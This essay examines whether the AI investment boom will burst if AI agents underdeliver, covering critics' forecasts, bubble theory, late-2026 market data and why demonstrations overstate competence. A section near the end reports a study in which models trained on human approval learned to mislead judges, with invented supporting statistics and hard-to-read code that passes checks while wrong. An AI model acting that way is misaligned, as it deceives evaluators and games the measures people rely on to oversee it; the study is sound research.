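# Whether the AI bubble will burst if AI agents fail to deliver, and why demonstrations can outrun competence

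## The AI investment boom and the argument that failing agents will end it

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on data centres, chips and AI companies that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. These companies' products run on generative models, which produce text, code, images or other output in response to a prompt. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent uses a model to plan and take a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking software, until it has finished a task. Companies promote this ability when they sell "agentic" products, but they use the word loosely. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026* cites a count by the research firm Gartner in which only about 130 of the thousands of products on the market were real agents.

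People often first see these systems in a demonstration, where presenters who want to impress choose what to show. Competence is the ability to do a whole class of tasks, including the unfamiliar and awkward cases. The technology critic Ed Zitron (2026) gave an example of the gap between the two in his paid newsletter, *Premium*. At the Consumer Electronics Show in January, the appliance maker LG showed a household robot that folded laundry very slowly, sometimes failed at it, and found lost keys only in a video. According to Zitron, LG had no intention of releasing the robot, but a reporter still suggested that it could mark a turning point.

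People and companies pay AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, for subscriptions or by the amount they use. The laboratories spend that income, and a great deal of investors' money, on renting computing capacity from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet) and neoclouds (younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out). The cloud companies buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. In July 2025, Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* cited an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Tesla together supplied about 42% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia also invests in laboratories and neoclouds that then pay for its chips. If users stop paying the laboratories, Nvidia should eventually lose revenue too, though perhaps not soon, since many of the contracts in between run for years.

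The Wall Street Journal put AI investment at 3.6% of US economic output in September 2026, compared with 2.2% for the railway building of the nineteenth century. Companies have also promised further spending, which Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, totals at about $4.6 trillion: more than $3 trillion that the Federal Reserve counts outside the balance sheets of the big technology companies, $895 billion that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale, and $718 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expect from OpenAI. That total probably counts some promises twice, since it can include both Anthropic's promise to rent computing from a cloud company and the cloud company's promise to lease the building. Share prices also depend on this spending. In October, Zitron (2026) calculated in *AI Had Better Work Out* that nine companies, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and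 Microsoft, made up 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100, although several of them also have large businesses that owe little to AI.

### The argument in five premises

Critics rarely set out in full the argument that failing agents will end all this. Put together from their essays, it runs as follows.

1. Demonstrations of generative models overstate the models' competence.
2. Investors and buyers form their expectations from demonstrations.
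3. Agentic products need the competence that the models lack, and so will fall short of what their sellers promise.
4. Today's prices and commitments make sense only if those products deliver.
5. When the shortfall shows, prices and investment will collapse.

Without a threshold, any bad month could be called a collapse. A workable threshold is that AI shares as a group fall 40% or more from their peak within two years and AI investment also shrinks.

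Agents matter so much to this argument because people want to hand them whole tasks without checking the work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft can read it and throw it away, but an agent that works unchecked is worth paying for only if it rarely makes mistakes.

A bust could come even if nobody had ever taken a demonstration at face value, since investors can overpay for plenty of other reasons. But the argument fails if agents come to do the work their sellers promise. It fails too if the laboratories can pay their bills from chatbots and other simpler products, or if disappointment spreads so slowly that prices sag over a decade and never crash. With five premises that all have to hold, fair confidence in each gives rather low confidence in the whole. Someone who puts each premise at 80%, granted the ones before it, should put the full story at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. (That is the chance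 of a bust by this particular route. Busts with other causes come on top.)

Investors seem undecided. ITPro observed that markets were pricing in two predictions at once, that AI spending is a bubble about to burst and that AI will wipe out established software companies from Salesforce to SAP. Investors who were sure that agents would fail would have little reason to sell their shares in those software companies.

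### Marcus and Zitron

Gary Marcus made an early version of this argument in his August 2023 essay *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*. Marcus, a scientist and author who has complained about false statements from AI systems for more than two decades, noted that valuations were based on expected trillion-dollar markets, while revenues were rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Most of that revenue came from help with programming and from writing text. He expected programmers to stay happy with the tools, because they are trained to find and fix a model's errors, but thought coding and quick copywriting could not come close to supporting the valuations. Only web search looked big enough to him and to the technology investor Roger McNamee. Search would require a cure for hallucination, the tendency of models to produce false information as if it were fact, and Marcus saw no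 reason to expect one soon. Without it, he wrote, "the bubble could easily burst".

That essay hardly mentions agents, coming closest when it says that models could not work reliably with outside tools. In 2023, then, the product that had to succeed was search, and models lacked the factual accuracy it needed.

By early 2025 agents had taken that place. Marcus agreed with the enthusiasts that agents would one day be worth trillions and do a huge share of all knowledge work. But he said this would not happen in 2025 or the two years after, and probably not that decade "except in narrow use cases". For 2025 he predicted only unreliable demos. His first example was a new ChatGPT feature for scheduling tasks, which has no value unless it works every time. He based the forecast on his view that agents need common sense, sound reasoning and an understanding of what the user means, and that generative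 models alone do not provide these. How accurate the forecast has been depends largely on whether programming counts as a narrow use case.

Marcus was more careful about when prices would fall. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in the summer of 2025, he wrote in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* that the timing was hard to judge, because valuations depend on unpredictable crowd psychology as well as on the technology.

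Zitron came to the subject from public relations. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he said he became interested when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff rallied around Altman in a way Zitron found cult-like. When he looked into the finances, he found that the big technology companies would not say what they earned from AI. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, he dates his first warnings to February and March 2024.

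Zitron's March piece, *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, explains the link between demonstration and expectation most clearly. Zitron wrote that ChatGPT at its launch could do "impressions of things that almost looked useful", so people could almost see how it might take over data entry or other dull work, even though it could not do that work. Reporters then wrote about what AI might do. Zitron gave the industry three quarters to prove itself. By that July, others who follow the industry's finances shared his doubts, and his *Pop Culture* discussed a Goldman Sachs report titled "Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?"

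In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Zitron called it a "big, stupid magic trick" in *The Subprime AI Crisis*. He complained partly that OpenAI's examples were mathematics and science problems whose answers could be known in advance, with none of the open-ended work that a business would pay for. He also quoted Altman's admission that o1 "still seems more impressive on first use" than after longer use, which is close to the argument's first premise and comes from someone selling the product. Some of his other evidence was weaker. He got o1 to miscount the states with an "A" in their names, which shows that the model was unreliable in September 2024 but very little about how its successors would perform. In July 2025 he nonetheless wrote in *The Hater's Guide* that agents did not work and never would.

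### What they say in late 2026

Both men now argue mainly from finance. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, conceded on 13 November that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He still thinks the models are unreliable, but he accepts that they may be improving and says only that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested, which is a much weaker claim than that agents will fail. His main argument is now that no laboratory has a moat, meaning a technical advantage that rivals cannot copy. They all use similar methods on similar data, so they undercut one another on price while training gets more expensive.

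Three days later, with technology shares falling, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have popped. One of his two main reasons was that Nvidia, which had financed many of its own customers, would probably stop doing so under the interim chief executive who had replaced Jensen Huang. That reason soon weakened, because by 26 November President Trump had intervened to reinstate Huang, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. The point about moats does not depend on who runs Nvidia.

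In a podcast conversation in September with the short seller Jim Chanos, Marcus cited a Reuters report that people still work behind the scenes of Muse, an agent from Meta that had become a sudden hit. *“AI空头”思考*, a write-up of the conversation by the Chinese journalist 龙, records that Marcus compared Muse to Facebook M, an earlier assistant from the same company. M won admiring headlines, but humans were operating it, it reached only 10,000 users, and after four or five years the company concluded that the plan would not work. Marcus added that the technology is better now and that the plan might work this time.

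In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, published in August, Zitron (2026) concedes that language models can speed up small units of work. He objects that nobody can trust them to get things right every time, even at tasks they mostly get right, and that such modest help does not justify the cost. On 20 November Zitron (2026) wrote in *Premium* that the bubble had not yet burst but was clearly going to. He still blames the press for believing the demonstration. With AI, he argues, unlike with the metaverse, the virtual world on which Meta spent some $70 billion, reporters had a real product to "half-glance at" before they assumed that all the other promises were true. In his December essay, though, he sees the danger in the cloud companies' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies' AI income increasingly depends on whether the two laboratories can pay what they have promised, and outsiders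 know little about when the payments are due or which contracts the laboratories could cancel.

McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook who discussed search with Marcus in 2023, has reached a similar conclusion. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, McNamee (2026) warned in October that AI generates errors, deskills young people and, above all, threatens financial stability.

Critics have challenged Zitron's record. His three-quarter deadline passed at the end of 2024, and investment kept growing. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", and found that Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. Meta earns its money from advertising, so this counts against Zitron's judgement of big technology companies more than against his view of agents.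 The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* makes a more serious criticism, that he has repeatedly announced the end and kept the same conclusion while changing his arguments for it. Changing arguments can be a response to new facts, but his December 2026 argument could hold even if agents work, whereas in 2025 he argued that they never would.

### Three rival answers

Some investors and analysts say there is no bubble, because demand exceeds supply. By October 2026 customers wanted more AI computing capacity than anyone could provide, and the price of renting it was rising, whereas prices usually fall in a glut. Peter Oppenheimer, the chief equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, has argued that rising profits support the rise in the large companies' shares. The dispute is over where the demand comes from. Zitron reports that about $24 billion of the roughly $34 billion Microsoft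 earned from AI in its 2026 financial year came from OpenAI, which relies on investors to fund part of its spending.

Others think the technology is real but parts of the market are overpriced. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in October 2025 that AI would pay off as cars and televisions did, even though most people involved in those did not do well. The usual precedent is the dot-com crash of 2000. The Argument notes that the internet became even bigger than its promoters had imagined, but Pets.com went out of business before that happened. On this view, prices are quite likely to fall, and a fall would be weak evidence about whether agents work.

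A third group expects a bust for other reasons. Chanos focuses on the hyperscalers' incremental return on invested capital, which is the extra profit they earn on each extra dollar they invest. By his figures, as 龙 reports them, this return peaked in 2024 and has dropped quickly since. If the decline continues, by mid-2027 even the best-placed hyperscaler will earn less on new investment than it pays for the capital. Chanos regards an AI data centre as an equipment-rental business whose machines break, age and need replacing. Good agents would not necessarily make it a good investment, because the gains can go to customers when providers compete. Marcus told the same podcast that the price of a token, the small unit of text that AI labs charge for, had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude in two or three years.

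## What a bubble is, and how it differs from a risky bet

Chanos may be right about data centres, but a poor return does not by itself make the boom a bubble. In a bubble, prices are well above fundamental value, and buyers pay the extra because they hope to sell at a higher price later. Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given the cash its owners can reasonably expect from it.

### Fundamental value and the bubble on top

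Analysts usually estimate fundamental value by adding up an asset's future cash, with a bigger discount for cash that is further away:

F = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C_T/(1 + r)^T + S/(1 + r)^T

C₁ is the first year's free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment), T is the last year of the forecast, S is the value in that year of all later cash flow, and r is the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking risk. Suppose a company will produce $10 billion of free cash flow next year, growing by 5% a year forever, and investors require 10%. The sum is then 10/(0.10 − 0.05), or $200 billion. With growth of 8%, it is $500 billion. Nobody knows an AI company's long-run growth to within three percentage points, so two careful analysts can easily disagree about whether the same price is a bubble.

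Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use the standard notation P = F + B, where P is the price and B is the bubble component. Perfectly rational investors may pay for B if they expect to get it back with the required return. A buyer today receives next year's cash and can sell at next year's price, and the two together have to yield r. The fundamental part does so by construction, so the bubble part must do so too:

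expected B next year = (1 + r) × B today

Suppose the $200 billion company sells for $250 billion, so B is $50 billion. At a required return of 10%, buyers must expect B to average $55 billion a year later. If they also see a 20% chance that it vanishes during the year, it must reach 55/0.8, or about $69 billion, if it survives, which is growth of 37.5% a year. After five years of such growth, the bubble has gone from a fifth of the price to almost half. A rational bubble therefore has to keep growing much faster than the company's earnings. It ends when buyers no longer expect other buyers to follow, which could happen even if agents worked well. Economists find the theory elegant, but *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) notes that recent evidence has gone against it.

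Other accounts begin with people's mistakes. Investors assume that recent gains will continue, or trust their own judgement too much, and those who disagree have trouble pushing the price back down. To bet against a share, a pessimist has to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back later for less. The potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. When few pessimists can afford this risk, the optimists set the price, even if average opinion is sensible. Pessimists have no ordinary way to short OpenAI, because it has not yet sold shares to the public.

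Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, as Wang and Chen summarise them, explain bubbles through credit. A new technology creates chances for profit, lenders finance people who want to invest, and the borrowed money drives prices up. Higher prices make borrowers look safer, so lenders lend more. When some borrowers cannot repay, lending shrinks and prices fall. Wang and Chen do not see the widespread household debt in AI that marks a housing bubble. They think this explanation becomes relevant to AI if companies borrow heavily to build data centres, or if suppliers finance their own customers.

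The failure of AI agents would matter on both accounts, but at different speeds. A disappointing product could change people's minds in a week if sentiment is holding prices up, but if credit is, buyers could be disappointed for years before a large debt falls due and the borrower cannot pay it.

### A fair bet that usually fails

An asset with a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion, and otherwise worth nothing, has a fair price of 0.1 × $20 trillion, or $2 trillion, ignoring discounting and any reward for risk. Nine times in ten, the price will fall to zero, and most people would probably call that a burst bubble even though nobody overpaid. An investor with hundreds of independent bets like this one would roughly break even.

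A success can be just as misleading. At $5 trillion the same asset is badly overpriced, because that price makes sense only if the chance of success is 25% rather than 10%. But one time in ten, the buyers still quadruple their money and seem to have had great foresight.

Prices can also crash long before the final result is known. If a bad year for agents cut the chance of success from 10% to 5%, the fair price would halve to $1 trillion, even if there had never been a bubble. So people who predict that failing agents will burst a bubble also need to show that investors put the odds of success higher than the evidence justified. The outcome of a single boom isn't enough to determine whether they did.

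### Can anyone spot a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate best known for arguing that market prices reflect the available information, doubts that anyone can establish whether a price rise is a bubble. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says nobody has found a statistical way to identify one. If soaring prices were too high, returns afterwards should be poor on average, and he finds that they are not. He also points out that any test of whether a price is wrong depends on the tester's model of what the asset should return, so an apparent bubble may only reflect a flaw in that model.

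Greenwood and colleagues tested this on US industries from 1928 to 2012. They looked for every case in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years and had beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. A five-year condition excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 of these run-ups. In 21 of them, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the following two years, which they counted as a crash.

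Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the next year and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. But the 21 industries that crashed had lost an average of 42% after two years, while the other 19 had gained 46%. The probability of a crash also rose steeply with the size of the run-up. It was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points, and 80% at 150 points.

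An investor could have known these odds and still lost money betting on a crash. Computer hardware shares first met the test in March 1999, then gained another 113% over 17 months before they collapsed. On average, the industries that crashed rose another 30% after meeting it before they peaked. Zitron had much the same trouble with his three-quarter deadline, but a short seller who is too early loses money.

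The run-ups that ended in a crash more often came with rising volatility, heavy issuing of new shares, an accelerating price and especially large gains for younger companies. In the US data, fast-growing sales did not help distinguish them from the run-ups that did not crash, though sales growth had some predictive power abroad. This weakens a common defence of AI prices, that revenue is growing too quickly for this to be a bubble.

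Forty cases is a small sample, and the effective sample is even smaller because several industries belonged to the same boom. Software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four cases in the dot-com years, and all four crashed. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the test in other countries, where they found 107 run-ups and 53 crashes. These cases are not fully independent either, but about one in two is probably the best available base rate for a crash in an industry that has risen this far.

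### Prices that rise and fall because people learn

Prices can soar and then fall without anyone being irrational. Suppose investors think that the company that will produce $10 billion next year is equally likely to see growth of 2%, 5% or 8%. It is worth $125 billion, $200 billion or $500 billion in those three cases, so a fair price today is the average, $275 billion. Once investors learn the growth rate, the price falls in two of the three cases. In the middle case it drops by 27%, even though growth matches the average they had forecast. Uncertainty had raised the price because, compared with 5% growth, 8% growth adds $300 billion to the company's value, while 2% growth subtracts only $75 billion.

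Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concluded from models of this kind that the prices of AI shares should fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Prices could crash, or earnings could grow faster than prices for years, and the models do not predict which.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) added a different reason for a fall in stock prices. In its model, a new technology starts in a sector too small to affect anyone's overall wealth. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity, so people watch the sector and update their estimate. If the estimate gets high enough, the whole economy switches to the new technology.

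Good news at first raises share prices in the small sector, because investors expect higher profits. But it also makes a general switch more likely. Owning other things protects investors if one small sector fails, but not if something the whole economy runs on fails. As the switch gets closer, they require a higher return, which is the r in the formula. Eventually the rise in r outweighs the higher expected profits, and prices fall.

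Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy adopted the new technology in about 2% of them. In those histories, the sector's market value rose relative to its book value and then fell, taking five years on average to go from peak to bottom. Nobody in the model could have predicted the fall, because nobody knew which technologies would be adopted. The rise and fall looks like a bubble only in hindsight, to people who study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns consistent with the model during the spread of American railways and of the internet.

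If this is how technology booms work, a fall in AI shares could be a sign that AI is succeeding, which is the opposite of what the argument about failing agents predicts. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, doubt that booms work this way. They reran the original code and found that the fall in prices depends on an artificial assumption that the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so risk jumps. When people can adopt at any time, good news only brings the expected adoption date gradually closer, and under the original settings prices rise throughout.

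Gutierrez and Ready also checked whether prices fell while profits were still improving, a pattern that only this mechanism should produce. In the dot-com crash, profitability fell sharply along with prices. Between October 2022 and December 2025, the prices and profitability of AI companies rose together. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this mechanism is unlikely to be the reason. Their criticism does not apply to the simpler effect of uncertain growth.

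### Testing AI layer by layer

Wang and Chen's paper, from May 2026, treats AI as a set of markets that can be overpriced separately. They distinguish seven layers.

| Layer | What supports prices | What could make prices too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Real demand, high margins, scarcity | Few customers, double ordering in a shortage, customers designing their own chips |
| Cloud platforms | Business customers, strong finances | Defensive building that earns low returns |
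| Data centres and power | Long-term demand, scarce electricity | Overbuilding, equipment that ages faster than the loans |
| Model developers | Rapid adoption | High computing costs, similar rival models, opaque private deals |
| Applications | Automation of particular kinds of work | Customers who can easily switch |
| Agents | Possible automation of whole tasks | Unreliability, legal liability, security failures |
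| Start-ups | Room to experiment | High valuations without revenue |

Unreliable agents would directly hurt only one of these layers. They would hurt chip makers if customers bought the chips to run agents, and we would have to look at revenue to know how far that is true.

Wang and Chen propose several tests for each layer. An analyst would estimate fundamental value under different scenarios and see how far the price exceeds it. Two statistical tests, SADF and GSADF, would check whether prices are growing explosively, with each rise leading to a larger one. Another method, LPPL, tests for faster-than-exponential growth with increasingly frequent swings, and a newer version adds a measure of hype taken from text. None of these can prove a bubble, since a young company's profits can grow explosively too.

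They also give a payback test, in which each year's AI revenue must cover the equipment's cost divided by its useful life in years, the running costs, and the required return on capital. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of equipment, spends $10 billion a year to run it and needs a 10% return. If the equipment lasts five years, the company needs $40 billion a year in revenue: $20 billion for the equipment, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for the return. If it lasts only three, the company needs about $53 billion. A modest error in estimating how long chips stay useful can turn a good investment into a bad one, whatever the chips are used for.

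Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and the least in the large, profitable suppliers of infrastructure. This conclusion is best read as an informed guess, because Wang and Chen did not run the tests. Their paper contains a framework, a plan for a future study and a reading of other people's evidence, but no new estimates. The claim that bubble signs are stronger in some layers than in others is the first hypothesis they list for testing.

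### Has the AI bubble burst?

Under the working definition, a burst means that prices fall by 40% or more within two years and AI investment shrinks. The price condition comes from Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash. The added investment condition excludes a stock-market scare that doesn't affect the building of data centres.

No standard index covers all AI shares. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chip companies, is a narrow substitute. It closed 2025 at 7,083 and more than doubled to a record 14,635 on 22 June 2026. By 20 November it was down to 8,409, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). That 42.5% fall in five months meets the threshold.

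The index then recovered a little. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) put the close on 4 December at 9,362, about 36% below the record. Another one-day fall of 6.4% would take the index back across the crash threshold. Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns, though, so a dip that lasted only days might not have counted as a crash in their data. Anyone who bought at the end of 2025 was still about 32% ahead.

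On 4 December, Nvidia lost nearly 8% while Anthropic rose more than 4% to a new high, its seventh daily gain in a row, the Chinese news site 每经网 reported. A report that OpenAI's sales had stalled, largely because of a lukewarm response to its newest model, triggered the day's selling. Critics describe this kind of link between product and price, but investors who had given up on AI would not have been buying Anthropic. The split also fits poorly with Wang and Chen's verdict, which placed chips among the best-supported layers and model developers among the most exposed.

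Investment had not visibly shrunk. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to late October was 110% higher than a year earlier, and that the company expected total revenue to rise again in the next quarter. Falling chip shares alongside rising sales look a little like the pattern that Gutierrez and Ready could not find in earlier data. But share prices depend on expected profits, and the news about OpenAI gave investors a reason to expect lower profits. As of early December 2026, chip shares had briefly met the price condition, AI shares as a group had not clearly met it, and the investment condition had not been met. If June was the peak, the two-year period runs until June 2028.

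## Why a convincing demonstration is weak evidence of competence

If AI shares fall far enough to count as a burst, critics will trace the fall to demonstrations, years earlier, that made generative models look more competent than they were. Demonstrations could mislead people in four ways. Presenters can show only their best attempt. Viewers can read too much into an honest demonstration. Training can make a model better at pleasing its judges than at doing the task. A model can also handle the part of a task that people test while failing at the part they need. Presenters control only the first of these, so honest presenters would not solve the whole problem.

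### Picking the best attempt

If a system succeeds at a task 40% of the time, a presenter who films five independent attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one good take. Even a system that succeeds only 15% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one good take in 20 attempts.

A viewer learns very little from such a video. Suppose she thinks the system is equally likely to be good, succeeding 95% of the time, or poor, succeeding 40% of the time. If she watches one unselected attempt succeed, she should raise her estimate that the system is good to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or 70%. If the presenter made five attempts and showed the best, she should raise it only to 52%, because a poor system would nearly always succeed at least once in five attempts. The recording is genuine in both cases, but she doesn't know how many attempts there were.

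A system may complete some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so a presenter can make a demonstration more convincing by choosing the right task than by repeating one until it works. The presenter can also clean up the inputs and cut out the waiting, as Google did in December 2023.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google promoted its new model, Gemini, with a video in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands and comment fluently as the person hid a ball under a cup, drew a duck and played a geography game with a map. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

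Deseret News (2023) reported that Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", so Gemini had received neither speech nor video. The voice in the video was reading out prompts that people had written, and Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* adds that Google put the narration on afterwards. A note with the video, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, mentioned only that the delays and answers had been shortened.

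A person also set up the map game that Gemini appeared to invent in the video, and gave Gemini an example of a right answer and a wrong one. The BBC learned this from a blog post Google published the same day explaining how it made the video. Gemini did then produce clues, and it could tell from still pictures whether the person was pointing to the correct country. The BBC called this impressive, but not the same as inventing a game.

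Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, defended the video as "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The prompts and answers were indeed genuine, but Google had hidden the human contribution. Somebody had picked out the frames that mattered and typed in what the model should do with them, and noticing what matters is much of the difficulty of following a live scene. Four months later, Gizmodo judged in *Google’s Gemini Demo* that the abilities in the video were still nowhere close to reality. Google added roughly what the video had shown, live conversation about a phone's camera picture, to its Gemini app in 2025, but anyone who had planned a product around the video in December 2023 would have been more than a year too early.

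### What people infer from one success

An unedited first take can also mislead people, because they judge machines the way they judge each other. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, criticized this habit in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015) and again in a 2017 essay on bad predictions about AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks points out that when we see a person perform one task, we can estimate how well they would do at others. This works well for people. For example, somebody who can solve problems in multivariable calculus can also solve single-variable ones, because nobody learns the first without the second. A machine may have one skill and lack the other, but we still judge it the same way. Brooks later made this the first of his *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that observers who see an AI system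 perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

Brooks drew on long experience rather than measurements. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected measurements. They asked people to predict how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their prediction. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks (collections of test questions) and ranged from law and chemistry to puzzles about footballers swapping positions.

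For most random pairs of questions, such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic, seeing the answer to the first did not change people's minds about the second. Vafa and colleagues therefore steered the survey towards pairs that did change their minds, and collected 18,972 examples. These were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to learn to predict when someone would revise a belief. It predicted that people would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A presenter who cuts the failures out of a video therefore removes the evidence most likely to change viewers' minds.

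Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight real models. They gave each pair of questions a score:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the probability a person assigns to a correct answer, and α sets how much mistakes matter. An α of 1 suits a person who will use the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, while an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, as one might with medical advice.

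GPT-4, then the strongest of the eight models, scored highest when mistakes mattered little, at 0.569 after scaling. When mistakes mattered a lot, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can give people false confidence and so do worse at the jobs they choose to give it.

The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca is very small, though, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs per model and beliefs that BERT estimated. With α at 99, the scaled score is roughly the average probability of a mistake that people assigned to the questions the model got wrong. On those questions, people put the chance of a mistake at about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. People were almost equally bad at foreseeing the errors of all eight models, and on average they expected each model to succeed on the questions it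 got wrong. This supports Brooks more than it supports the claim that stronger models are worse.

The models in the experiment date from 2023 and early 2024, so we cannot infer from the ranking how the models of late 2026 would compare. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. People's habit of generalising should change more slowly, although Vafa and colleagues expect it to change as users learn what models can do. People in their survey also saw only one answer, while a buyer who tries a product for a month has much more evidence.

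### Training a model for approval

Developers have usually finished training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This improves the model if people can recognise a good answer, but it also rewards answers that merely look good if people approve of them.

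In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by comparing what human judges approved with results known to be correct. They gave one model questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and asked it to choose one and argue for it. They gave another model hard programming problems.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model with RLHF. One used ratings of the same kind of answers and arguments, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to learn from. Judges in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

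They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. In all three set-ups, they approved more of the outputs from the model after RLHF, although the share of outputs that were correct barely rose.

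| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

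The last column covers only the problems that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF. On programming, the judges spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy.

RLHF changed the models' wrong outputs. Before it, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which judges noticed. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with better-sounding invented evidence, such as statistics. After RLHF, the programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges relied on tests, and its wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. On one problem, its program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test its judge tried.

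In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, so the result could simply reflect that choice of reward. However, they found that this reward agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as one judge's verdicts agreed with another's. The Chatbot Arena result is less open to this objection, because developers do use such preferences. A more serious limit is that the judges were weak from the start. With three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, they were wrong about two times in five before RLHF, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Experts with an afternoon might have been much harder to mislead. But the audience at a product launch has about as much time as these judges had, and usually can't run any tests.

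Both models (versions of Llama-2 and DeepSeek-Coder with about seven billion adjustable parameters) were small even for 2023, so the 65% and 48% figures can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. Wen and colleagues also ran a comparison that suggests where the problem will have shrunk. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models became more correct and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Since 2024 the leading laboratories have trained models heavily on mathematics and code with answers that a computer can check. Strategy memos and market summaries have no such answers, so developers still depend on somebody's opinion of whether the work looks good.

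### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

The fourth problem is that a model's abilities can be uneven in ways that a person's rarely are, so a test that works for people may not work for the model. This problem would remain even if nobody selected the examples and training rewarded only correct work.

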